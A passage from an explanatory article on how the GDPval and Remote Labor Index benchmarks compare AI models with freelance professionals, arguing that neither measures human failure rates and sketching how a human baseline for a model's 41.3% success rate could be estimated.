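The Center for AI Safety also found that the models' success rate did not fall as projects took people longer. The models failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes. A crossing point based on task length therefore makes little sense for this kind of work. On GDPval, however, models won less often as tasks got longer, so the pattern depends on which jobs a benchmark includes.

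Even this benchmark leaves out much of what freelancers do, including tutoring and other work that involves talking to the client, and projects that require a team. Mazeika and colleagues warn that a system could complete every project in the benchmark and still do worse than people at the excluded work.

### What both benchmarks leave out

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both use a professional's finished work as the standard, so neither measures how often professionals fail. In the Remote Labor Index, the human result by definition completes the project successfully. Freelancers chose which past work to sell, and the researchers then reduced 550 projects to 240. Projects that a freelancer abandoned or a client rejected were unlikely to be included.

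GDPval's comparisons show whether a model's work is better than one professional's, but not whether that professional would have succeeded on another attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of time saved ignore the possibility that the human work is unsatisfactory too. The estimates also leave out the time someone would normally spend checking that work.

Comparing Fable 5.2's 41.3% with a human success rate of 100% would therefore be wrong. To find the human rate, the researchers could hire a second freelancer for each project and have the same evaluators compare the new work with the original. If the two freelancers were equally skilled and the evaluators judged 40% of the pairs equally good, the second freelancer's work would match or beat the original 70% of the time. The rate would be lower if the original freelancers had sold only their best work.

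If the second group succeeded 45% of the time, Fable 5.2 would be about as reliable as they are on these projects, but if they succeeded 85% of the time, it would be less than half as reliable. Repeating all 240 projects would cost about $144,000 at the prices the original freelancers reported.
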